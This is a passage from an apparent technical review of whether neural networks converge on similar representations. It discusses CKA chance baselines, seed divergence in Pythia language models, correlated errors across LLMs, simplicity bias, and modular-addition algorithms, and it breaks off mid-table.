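All these experiments compare networks of the same general design. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared several recurrent architectures on three tasks and found that their representations clustered by architecture, under both CKA and a measure based on canonical correlations. This is consistent with the averaging account, because different architectures can have different limits. It would be evidence against the coverage account only if the clusters did not move closer together as the networks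 grew. One could test this directly by training two architectures on the same data at several widths and checking whether the similarity between them, corrected for chance, increases with width.

### How much similarity to expect by chance

The correction matters because CKA rises with width by chance, a result that Gröger and colleagues derived from the covariances between features. If one scales every feature to have a variance of 1, the covariance between a feature of one representation and an unrelated feature of the other is zero on average. In a sample of $n$ inputs, however, the square of that covariance averages $1/(n-1)$. CKA adds up the squares for all pairs of features, so positive and negative values do not cancel. With $d_x$ features in one representation and $d_y$ in the other, the expected total is

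$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1} .$$

After normalisation, two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors of width $d$ have a CKA of roughly $d/(n+d)$. Gröger and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, with $d/n$ ranging from 0.19 to 8. Random vectors with these ratios would have a CKA between 0.16 and 0.89. Trained networks usually concentrate their variation in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline, so Gröger and colleagues estimated it for each pair of models by shuffling the inputs.

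If $s$ is the observed score and $c$ is the threshold from the shuffled scores, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

Suppose two small models score 0.50 against a threshold of 0.16, and two large models score 0.90 against a threshold of 0.89. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.40 to 0.09.

As described earlier, calibration removed much of the relation between language-model capability and CKA but left the relation for nearest neighbours almost unchanged. Calibration had a similar effect on other measures that use the whole representation as it had on CKA. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible.

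These correlations are still above zero, and a threshold near 0.9 makes a trend hard to detect. Using more inputs would make the test more sensitive, because with 100,000 inputs, even random vectors with 8,192 features would have a CKA below 0.1.

Gröger and colleagues also compared language models with four sizes of the video model VideoMAE, all fine-tuned on the same clips. The nearest-neighbour score rose clearly with language-model capability only for the two larger video models. The two smaller ones seemed to limit the similarity however capable the language model was. Both results fit the capacity hypothesis, according to which networks converge only when both are large enough.

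The measurement objection applies to the rising CKA that Kornblith and colleagues reported and to the CKA results of Vyas and colleagues, but not to comparisons of outputs, which don't require a kernel. The evidence that wide networks of the same design compute nearly the same function is therefore stronger than the evidence that their representations converge.

Calibration also doesn't remove the effects of averaging, because two wide layers with random directions both preserve the distances between the same inputs. Comparisons between seeds therefore still require untrained networks as controls. Averaging is a less plausible explanation for the trend between language and vision models, which have no obvious common limit because their architectures and kinds of input differ. Either coverage or broader training data could explain that trend.

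### Shared neighbours and shared distances

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* disputes this conclusion, because the nearest-neighbour score depends only on which inputs are close, whereas CKA also depends on how close they are. A fair comparison of local and global structure needs a global measure that ignores distances.

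The measure it introduces compares the minimum spanning trees of two representations. A minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, every score was above chance after calibration, and the scores generally rose with model size. They had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour scores.

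Part of this correlation follows from how the tree is built. The tree always links each input to its single nearest neighbour, so at least half of the links in any tree are nearest-neighbour links. The result suggests that agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods, but the tree is not an independent test of global structure.

To study distances, the researchers kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight of

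$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D - \log D'|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are its lengths in the two representations, after adjusting for their overall scale. A smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement.

| $\tau$ | Weight if one length is 10% greater | Nearest-neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

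The first two rows are roughly what we would expect if the shared links typically differed in length by 10% to 20%. The distances are therefore not very different, but very few match closely. Local and global scores fell at almost the same rate, which supports the claim that the main contrast is between relations and distances. Local and global scores did differ at a much stricter setting, $\tau = 0.0001$, where 89.7% of the local scores but only 40.2% of the global ones remained significantly above chance.

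A stricter measure inevitably lowers the scores, so their relation with model size is more informative. Within model families, the rank correlation between size and similarity weakened at both scales as the distance requirement tightened. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor would not have changed their ranks, although very small scores may also be noisier. The same pattern appeared between video and text models, and with a different definition of distance that adapts to the local shape of the data.

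Larger models thus agree more about which inputs are related, but there is much weaker evidence that they agree more about the distances between them. This is a problem for the coverage account only if the optimum fixes those distances. The cube and the box solved the same three tasks equally well with different distances, so networks that reach an optimum can still have different geometries.

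## Language models trained from different seeds and at different sizes

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, so two models can have the same top choice but different probabilities. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared these probabilities between models that differed only in their seeds, at each of five sizes and throughout training.

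### Disagreement about the next token

Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token $s$ after the same context, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)} .$$

The divergence is 0 if the models give identical probabilities and has no upper limit. Suppose there are only two tokens, "yes" and "no". One model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09, even though both models prefer "yes". Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and over many contexts. They defined convergence as the negative of this average, so convergence rises as the models become more alike.

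Earlier researchers had correlated the models' predictions instead, but correlation can miss differences between models. If two models based their predictions only on how common each word is, and one was consistently more confident, their predictions would correlate almost perfectly.

Fehlauer and colleagues used Pythia transformers with 14, 31, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters. They compared five seeds at each size, or ten pairs per size, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text at intervals from training step 0 to step 128,000. Models of every size were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, so the effect of size can be separated from that of the amount of data, which isn't possible with the Gemma 3 family. Only the three smallest sizes had the same learning rate.

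### Four phases of training

| Phase | Training steps | What the models have learned | Similarity across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely | Barely changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | How common each token is, regardless of context | Rises quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | How to begin using context | Falls quickly |
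| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | How to use context better | Rises slowly, depending on size |

The models' predictions improved throughout, even while the models grew less alike. To see how this can happen, suppose "yes" follows one context with probability 0.9 and another, equally common context with probability 0.1. Two models that predict from the overall frequencies alone give "yes" a probability of 0.5 in both contexts. Their loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual next token, is 0.69, and the divergence between them is 0.

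One model then learns the first context and the other learns the second. Each model's loss falls to 0.51, but the average divergence between them rises to 0.44. Once both models have learned both contexts, the loss is 0.33 and the divergence is 0 again. Models that fit the data perfectly must agree, but before that point they can diverge by learning different things first.

The last phase began around the time the models became better at using long contexts. Researchers link this ability to induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same continuation will follow. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two changes coincided.

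Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged, and finished training about as far apart as they had started. Their similarity at the start reflected no shared knowledge, because untrained models give every token roughly the same probability. Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions.

This result supports the capacity hypothesis for the models' outputs. The effect of size became clear only late in training, which fits the coverage account better than the averaging account. Differences in learning rate could have contributed to the effect but cannot fully explain it, because size also mattered among the three smallest models. A simplicity bias that grew stronger with size would lead to the same result.

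### Frequent and rare tokens

Fehlauer and colleagues also grouped the contexts by the token that actually came next. When that token was common, the models' similarity levelled off at a fairly high value in the third phase, but when it was rare, similarity fell sharply and ended below its starting level. The models were more similar before function words, such as "the" and "would", than before nouns, verbs and adjectives. Even for models with 410 million parameters, similarity before nouns ended no higher than it began.

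Function words are also common, so the team fitted a regression that included frequency, part of speech and model size, and frequency still mattered. Unpredictability alone does not explain the pattern well, because similarity was high for the most predictable tokens but differed little among the rest. The link with frequency fits the idea that each training example constrains the solution, since a model sees few examples of a rare word. However, the team did not vary frequency experimentally, and rare words differ from common ones in many other ways.

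The four phases also appeared, broadly, when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence in a pair. MultiBERT, a family of transformers that fill in missing words, showed the last two phases, but its saved versions start too late to show the first two. The main experiment covers only small models of one design trained on one mostly English dataset. The KL divergence requires models to divide text into the same tokens, which rules out most comparisons between families. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models trained from different seeds across three architectures (transformers, Mamba and RWKV), but it uses correlations, which can hide differences in confidence.

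Fehlauer and colleagues measured only outputs, which matters most for the three hypotheses because models' predictions could reconverge while their internal representations stayed as different as before.

### Larger models and their untrained versions

*Convergence Without Understanding* compares the internal activations of much larger models, although these come from different developers rather than different seeds. Usama and Chang gave 16 models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning, and recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The main comparisons covered all 91 pairs of the 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other two models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, were used to check whether the results held at a larger scale.

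These models had a lower average CKA after training (0.612) than before it (0.864). CKA's sensitivity to width probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because the nearest-neighbour score also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435, and the chance level for that score is about 0.01 with 800 problems.

An untrained transformer assigns random vectors to tokens and mixes them, so prompts that share many words or have the same format will probably have similar representations in any such network. This could produce high similarity between networks without any learning, especially when the problems come from four sources with different formats. If so, a high score between trained models is weak evidence for any of the three hypotheses.

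Usama and Chang attribute the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics in the data, but the untrained baseline cannot establish this. Training might have preserved part of the original geometry, or replaced all of it with a new geometry that the models also partly share. Comparing each trained model with untrained versions of the other models would help, because a geometry inherited from the architecture should appear in both.

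The baseline also combines the effect of the architecture with that of the prompts. All 16 models are transformers, so the comparison cannot show whether a different architecture would have produced less similarity.

Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, where a model first turns tokens into vectors, and infer that the similarity in later layers comes from learned processing. That inference is hard to reconcile with the high similarity of untrained models. A score of exactly zero is also suspicious, because even unrelated representations normally score above zero. If every prompt ended with the same token, the embedding at that position would never vary, and the zero would not be evidence that the later similarity is learned.

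### More alike where they fail

Usama and Chang then sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them.

| Problems | Solved by | CKA | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 to 4 models | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Easy | 10 to 14 models | 0.830 | 0.584 |

The models' representations were more similar on the problems that most of them failed. Including the two largest models changed the difference little, and it also appeared in four models without instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests.

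Representations were clearly more similar on hard problems than on easy ones for science and common misconceptions, but the difference was negligible for everyday reasoning. In mathematics the effect reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that successful models have to work alike in arithmetic because few methods give the right answer, while other subjects allow several methods. Their explanation resembles the multitask hypothesis, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

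The CKA values are difficult to interpret, because with about 200 problems in each group, even random vectors of width 2,048 would have a CKA of about 0.9. The nearest-neighbour scores are better evidence because they are far above chance. The comparisons within subjects use even fewer problems, and the chance level of CKA is higher for smaller groups. Within a subject, whichever group is smaller, easy or hard, could therefore show higher CKA even if difficulty had no effect.

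Usama and Chang propose that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard problem, and that this makes them combine the words in similar ways. In six models, the diffuseness of attention on a problem correlated negatively with the number of models that solved it (−0.41 to −0.48). They did not test whether changing the attention changes the similarity between models.

The result adds to the evidence from models of molecules that networks can resemble one another because they share a limitation. It does not contradict the multitask hypothesis, which concerns networks that solve their tasks. Similarity also depended on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models were much more alike in the layers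 that represented the question than in those that produced the answer.

### Similar mistakes

Two capable models often give the same answer because both are right. Agreement on a wrong answer is more informative, since there are several ways to be wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

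| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The regression for HELM predicts that two models from different companies will give the same wrong answer on 74% of the questions they both miss if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and on 52% if each is one standard deviation below.

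Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that uses the models' probabilities. Let $c$ be the chance that two models choose the same option if each picks according to its probabilities, and let $c_0$ be the chance for two independent models with the same accuracy. The score is

$$\kappa = \frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0} .$$

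Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 on average. Independent models would agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If the two models actually agree with probability 0.64, their score is 0.25.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Their similarity score, which corrects for accuracy, was higher in the more accurate groups on both benchmarks, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one. A measure of the distance between the models' probabilities, which does not correct for accuracy, showed no clear trend. The similarity concerns them because a model that checks another model's work will miss the mistakes they share.

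Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Random choice is therefore a low baseline. If two independent models, when wrong, chose one option 80% of the time and two others 10% each, they would agree on 66% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong options that are closer to being right.

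Errors in the answer key could even create the trend for more accurate models to agree more often when they are marked wrong. Suppose that 3% of four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that all models give the same, truly correct answer to them. On the other questions, the models make independent mistakes and choose among the wrong options at random. Two models that each miss 40% of those other questions would give the same answer on 44% of all the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that each miss 10%, the figure would be 84%, because they make fewer real mistakes and the faulty questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

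Multiple-choice tests can also measure a preference for certain answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) traced the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, to such a preference. That pattern depended on a single one-billion-parameter model. A weakness of small models is unlikely to explain similarity that rises with accuracy. Errors are also correlated on questions without answer options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when 15 small models estimated numerical quantities, their errors had an average correlation of about 0.65 after allowing for extreme questions. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

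### Shared data as a rival explanation

Shared training data could explain these similarities without any pressure towards a common optimum. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can learn the same facts and misconceptions. If more capable models were trained on more of that text, similarity will rise with capability.

Models from different developers may still share an origin or training data. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, but agreement that close suggests a common origin. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They suggest that developers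 may use similar instruction data.

Goel and colleagues also compared the effects of data and architecture, using two Falcon3 models from the same developer. One is a transformer and the other uses the Mamba architecture, which processes text through a running internal state instead of attention. The comparison models were transformers of similar accuracy from the Llama and Mistral families.

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
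|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

Sharing a developer mattered more for the similarity of base models than sharing an architecture, whereas the most similar pairs of instruction-tuned models were transformers from different developers. Goel and colleagues tentatively conclude that training data and fine-tuning may matter more than architecture, but they had only one base and one instruction-tuned Mamba model, too few to be sure.

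*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) takes a more direct approach by varying how much models' datasets and tasks overlap. It labels the same data in different ways, so that models can share inputs without sharing a task. To find out whether capability makes models alike beyond the effect of shared text, researchers would also have to train models of several sizes on separate bodies of text and check whether their errors and representations still became more similar as the models got larger.

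## Whether networks prefer simple solutions, and whether the simple solution is unique

The simplicity bias hypothesis combines three claims: networks tend to learn simple solutions, this tendency is stronger in larger networks, and it leads different networks to the same solution. The third claim does not follow from the first two, because a problem may have many equally simple solutions.

Researchers also mean several things by "simple". *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) lists work on classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between classes, on representations that use few directions, on functions with short descriptions, and on networks that learn functions in order of increasing complexity.

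### A preference for functions with short descriptions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network small enough for them to count the functions it computes. The network had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes/no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a table of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such tables.

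They drew random weights up to ten billion times, without any training, and recorded which function each network computed. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. Instead, some functions appeared often, and all of the frequent ones were simple. This fits a bound from algorithmic information theory on the probability $P(f)$ that random weights produce the function $f$:

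$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b} .$$

Here $K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest program that produces the table, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. The bound therefore prevents complex functions from being common but allows simple ones to be rare. It implies that any strong bias must favour simple functions, but the experiment was needed to show that such a bias exists.

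No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so they used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of compressing files. One reads the table from left to right and cuts it into chunks, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not appeared before. If there are $N$ chunks reading forwards and $N'$ reading backwards, the complexity of a table with 128 entries is

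$$K = 7 \times \frac{N+N'}{2} ,$$

where 7 is the base-2 logarithm of 128. A table with the same answer throughout is an exception and has a complexity of 7.

One function outputs yes if the first input is on and no otherwise. With the inputs in numerical order, its table has 64 noes followed by 64 yeses. The table splits into three chunks: a single no, then 63 noes and a yes, then 63 yeses. Read backwards, it also has three chunks, so $K = 21$. The function that outputs yes if an odd number of inputs are on has 13 chunks in each direction, so $K = 91$. If $a = 1$, the upper limit on the probability of the first function is 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, times that of the second.

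Most earlier work could not show that this bias affects what networks learn, because it had no way to change the bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, weakened the preference for simple functions by using larger initial weights in deep networks whose neurons use the tanh function, an S-shaped curve. They trained networks with stronger and weaker biases on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes and usually learned functions more complex than the correct one. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

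Even in the weakly biased networks, random weights produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra unit of complexity, so a random network of this kind still usually computes a complex function. In the more strongly biased networks, the probability of a given function roughly halved with each unit. This cancelled the doubling, so a random one of these networks is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

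Larger initial weights also made fully connected networks less accurate on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. These tasks have too many possible functions to count, but a different complexity measure suggested that the simplicity bias had weakened in the same way.

Both teams argue that the preference for simple solutions comes mainly from the architecture rather than the training algorithm. In their tests, training found each function about as often as expected if networks were drawn at random and only those that fit the data were kept. The agreement is approximate. Noise in the training algorithm may also favour some networks over others that compute the same function, and comparing functions cannot reveal this.

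### A preference for representations that use few directions

Evidence about functions does not settle what happens inside a network. Huh (2024), in *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis by the first author of the paper that proposed the three causes, studied the representations directly. The measure of simplicity is effective rank, which reflects how many directions a representation uses and how evenly it uses them. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the kernel, which measure its extent in each direction, then

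$$\rho = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \ln \bar\sigma_i , \qquad \bar\sigma_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} .$$

The quantity $e^{\rho}$ can be read as an effective number of directions. The cube in the earlier example has three equal singular values, so $\rho = 1.10$ and the effective number is 3. The box that is ten times as long in the colour direction has singular values in the ratio 100:1:1, so $\rho = 0.11$ and the effective number is 1.1. By this measure, the box is much simpler than the cube, although it keeps all the information in the cube.

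Huh drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks with 1 to 16 layers. The deeper networks' representations had lower effective rank, with or without nonlinear neurons. Training moved the rank towards that of the task, but deeper networks still ended with lower ranks. Huh found the same effect of depth with six nonlinear functions, including tanh and ReLU (which changes negative sums to zero). In linear networks, the effect also appeared with several training algorithms, and even when Huh took the best of 100,000 random networks.

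Deep networks start with a low rank, but this does not fully explain why they also finish with one. Huh gave shallow linear networks the same low-rank starting distribution as a 32-layer network, and they still learned representations of higher rank than the deep networks did.

The preference for simple solutions can be strong enough to prevent a network from solving its task. Shallow networks learned linear functions of every rank that Huh tested, but deep networks failed to fit the high-rank ones, despite a wide search over training settings. Extra depth can therefore make some solutions harder to learn even when the network could represent them.

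Another of Huh's experiments changed the bias without changing capacity. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. Replacing $W$ with a product such as $W_2W_1$ adds weights and depth but doesn't change which functions the network can compute, provided the middle layer is wide enough. In a small convolutional network, replacing each linear part with four linear layers lowered the rank of the representation and raised accuracy from 57.0% to 63.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

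Low rank may not have caused the improvement. When Huh penalised effective rank instead of expanding the network, accuracy rose only to 57.2%. The penalty may have been hard to optimise, or low rank may be a side effect of whatever made the expanded networks better. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes low rank in the weights from low rank in the representations, so "low-rank bias" can refer to either.

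### Size, depth and the choice of neuron

Huh's results support the claim that the bias grows with depth, but the simplicity bias hypothesis is usually stated for network size in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network is large enough to compute nearly all functions, adding parameters should barely change the probability of each function, because the bound on that probability depends mainly on the function's complexity. If they are right, making such a network larger would not strengthen its preference for simple functions.

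They also compared networks with zero, one, two, five and eight hidden layers. Complex functions became more common as the number of layers rose from zero to two, probably because the smallest networks could not compute them. Beyond two layers, simpler functions became more common. Increasing a network's size can therefore make complex functions more or less likely, depending on its starting size.

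In the tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues, adding layers could weaken the bias toward simple functions. Large initial weights put these networks in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and adding layers pushed them further into it. Both larger initial weights and more layers reduced accuracy on the image tasks. But in ReLU networks, the scale of the initial weights hardly affected the preference for simple functions.

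These results do not necessarily contradict Huh's finding that rank falls with depth in tanh networks, because the measures and initial weights differed. But they show that "larger networks are simpler" is too general to test without specifying the kind of neuron, the initial weights and the measure. Teney and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that the bias of untrained networks depends on components such as ReLU neurons, shortcuts between layers and normalisation, and that other designs can favour more complex functions.

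Width seems to matter less than depth in at least one setting. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that when a two-layer network starts with small weights, its features cluster early in training around a few directions that do not depend on the number of hidden neurons. This result supports convergence across networks of different widths, but not the claim that wider networks have a stronger bias, at least in this early phase.

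No experiment described here tests the claim on large modern networks while holding the data and training method constant. The evidence is strongest for depth in small networks and weakest for the total number of parameters, which is what "larger" usually means for language models.

### Many simple solutions

Huh's thesis suggests that deeper networks prefer not only simple solutions but the same simple solutions. The random networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how far this goes before training. The probability of the function with rank $r$, counting from the most common, was close to

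$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} .$$

If this curve holds for all functions, the most common one has a probability of 1.1%, and two random networks compute the same function about once in 4,800 pairs. Without any bias, they would match once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs. Even with the bias, nearly all pairs differ, and about 60% of the matches are on the most common function.

Training data rules out many more functions but still leaves more than one. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 different sets of initial weights on half the table, the networks learned many different functions, even with the strong bias. Their test answers did agree more closely, since two networks that each get at most 5% wrong can disagree on at most 10%. When the correct function is simple, a simplicity bias that makes networks more accurate therefore also makes their outputs more similar.

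Representations have more freedom. The box that is ten times as long in the colour direction and the one that is ten times as long in the weight direction both keep all eight objects apart. The effective number of directions is 1.1 for both, so they are equally simple by Huh's measure, but their CKA is only 201/10,002, or about 0.02. Two cubes, which are less simple, have a CKA of 1. A preference for low rank can therefore make representations less alike unless something else, such as the data or the task, determines which directions the networks keep.

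### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is a useful test because small networks can learn it perfectly and researchers can work out how they do it. The Clock and Pizza algorithms, which Zhong and colleagues described in 2023, both place the numbers evenly around a circle.

The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. A network does this by multiplying coordinates. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers, then

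$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b ,$$

and there is a matching formula for the sine.

The Pizza algorithm starts with the point halfway between the two numbers. For 9 and 5, this midpoint is at 210°, the average of their angles, and doubling that gives 60° again. Finding the midpoint requires only addition, but the method fails when the two numbers are opposite. The midpoints for 8 + 2 and 9 + 3 are both at the centre of the circle, although the answers are 10 and 12. On a clock with an odd number of hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite, so the network needs other circles on which the same numbers are arranged in a different order.

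Which algorithm is simpler depends on what one counts. Clock has to multiply the two inputs but works equally well for every pair. Pizza avoids that multiplication but works less well for some pairs, so it needs other circles to compensate. Networks can learn either one, and Zhong and colleagues found that some used both at once. A general preference for simplicity does not predict which algorithm a network will learn unless one specifies how much complexity a multiplication adds compared with an extra circle.

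Later work disputes that the two are really different algorithms. In the shared high-level structure that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes, groups of neurons each work out partial information about the sum and the network combines it. One can see the common structure by writing the score that a network gives to a possible answer $c$ when adding $a$ and $b$ on a clock with $p$ hours:

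$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} A_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right) .$$

Each $k$ corresponds to a circle on which consecutive numbers are $k$ steps apart, and each circle's term is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. At this level of description, the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ only in the weight $A_k$ they give each circle. In the Clock algorithm, $A_k = 1$. In the Pizza algorithm, $A_k = |\cos(\pi k(a-b)/p)|$, which gives a circle less weight when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on it.

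Networks that implement the same abstract algorithm can still have different representations, because they can use different circles. With $p = 59$, there are 29 different circles, which give 23,751 possible sets of four. If two networks each give equal weight to their four circles, the CKA between their representations of the input numbers is the fraction of circles they share, so it is 1 if they share all four, 0.25 if they share one, and 0 if they share none. For sets chosen at random, the average is 0.14.

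No measure of simplicity that ignores the arbitrary names of the numbers can remove this freedom. When $p$ is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant keeps every sum correct. With $p = 7$, for example, multiplying by 3 turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 6 + 2 = 1, which is also correct modulo 7. This relabelling turns a network that uses one set of circles into an equally good network that uses another. With $p = 59$, each set of four circles has 28 counterparts that are equally simple by any such measure.

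Networks trained on modular addition may well converge to one abstract algorithm, but the simplicity bias hypothesis is about representations, and two equally simple networks trained on this task can have representations with a CKA of zero. Natural data may have fewer exact symmetries than modular addition, which would allow fewer such differences.

### Pushing recurrent networks off their usual solution

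Networks sometimes learn almost the same solution. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) studied this in recurrent networks trained on tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue that selects one of them, and it must report the running total of the selected stream.

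Networks usually solve this task with two line attractors, one for each cue. A line attractor is a row of states where the network's activity stays unless new input moves it, so the position along the row stores the running total. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights, and all 40 learned this solution. Linear regression could predict each network's activity almost perfectly from that of any other, with slight exceptions at the largest scales.

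To find out whether other solutions existed, they trained a new network with an added penalty for resembling an earlier one:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda S .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary task error, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $S$ is the share of the earlier network's activity that a linear function of the new network's activity can predict. They left out the activity that directly drives the output, because any two successful networks must have that in common. They then trained a third network with a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

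They avoided CKA as the penalty because a network could lower it without changing its solution. Suppose the earlier network uses two directions of equal variance, and the new one copies both but adds ten irrelevant directions, each with ten times the variance. Their CKA falls to 0.04, even though the new network carries out the same computation. Adding these directions would not lower the penalty they chose, because the earlier network's activity would still be fully predictable from the new one's.

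The penalised networks learned to keep the running total with oscillating activity instead of a row of stable states. The shape of the oscillation, rather than its location, distinguished the two cues. These networks differed from the usual solution far more than any two of the 40 ordinary networks differed from each other, both in their representations and in a separate measure of how activity changes over time.

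Qian and Pehlevan also found alternative solutions for two other tasks. In one, the network had to remember the latest signal on each of three channels. Ordinary networks do this by settling into a different stable state for each combination of signals, while the alternative networks kept the information in constantly changing activity. Some alternatives performed better than the usual solutions under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

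These experiments provide good evidence that the tasks allow more than one solution and that ordinary training strongly favors some solutions over others. The task alone therefore cannot explain why the 40 networks are similar, contrary to the strictest version of the multitask argument. Other learning systems may also favor different solutions. Qian and Pehlevan cite earlier work in which a large population of trained networks covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings.

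It is less clear that the preference is for simplicity. The penalty discouraged resemblance to particular networks, not simplicity, so it would have pushed networks away from any default solution, even a complicated one. Line attractors seem simpler than oscillations, and they fit the usual description of simple recurrent solutions as small arrangements of stable states and other low-dimensional structures. But researchers based that description partly on solutions found in trained networks. Varying regularisation in recurrent networks is a more direct way to change a preference for simplicity.

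### Defining simplicity before seeing the result

If researchers choose the measure of simplicity after seeing what networks learn, they can nearly always find one by which the result is simple. The table below shows how much choice they have, using four measures that Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to the functions from the Boolean experiment. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are split between yes and no. The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs for which some single-bit change would alter the answer. Sensitivity is the average share of single-bit changes that alter the answer.

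| Function | Lempel–Ziv complexity | Entropy | Critical sample ratio | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
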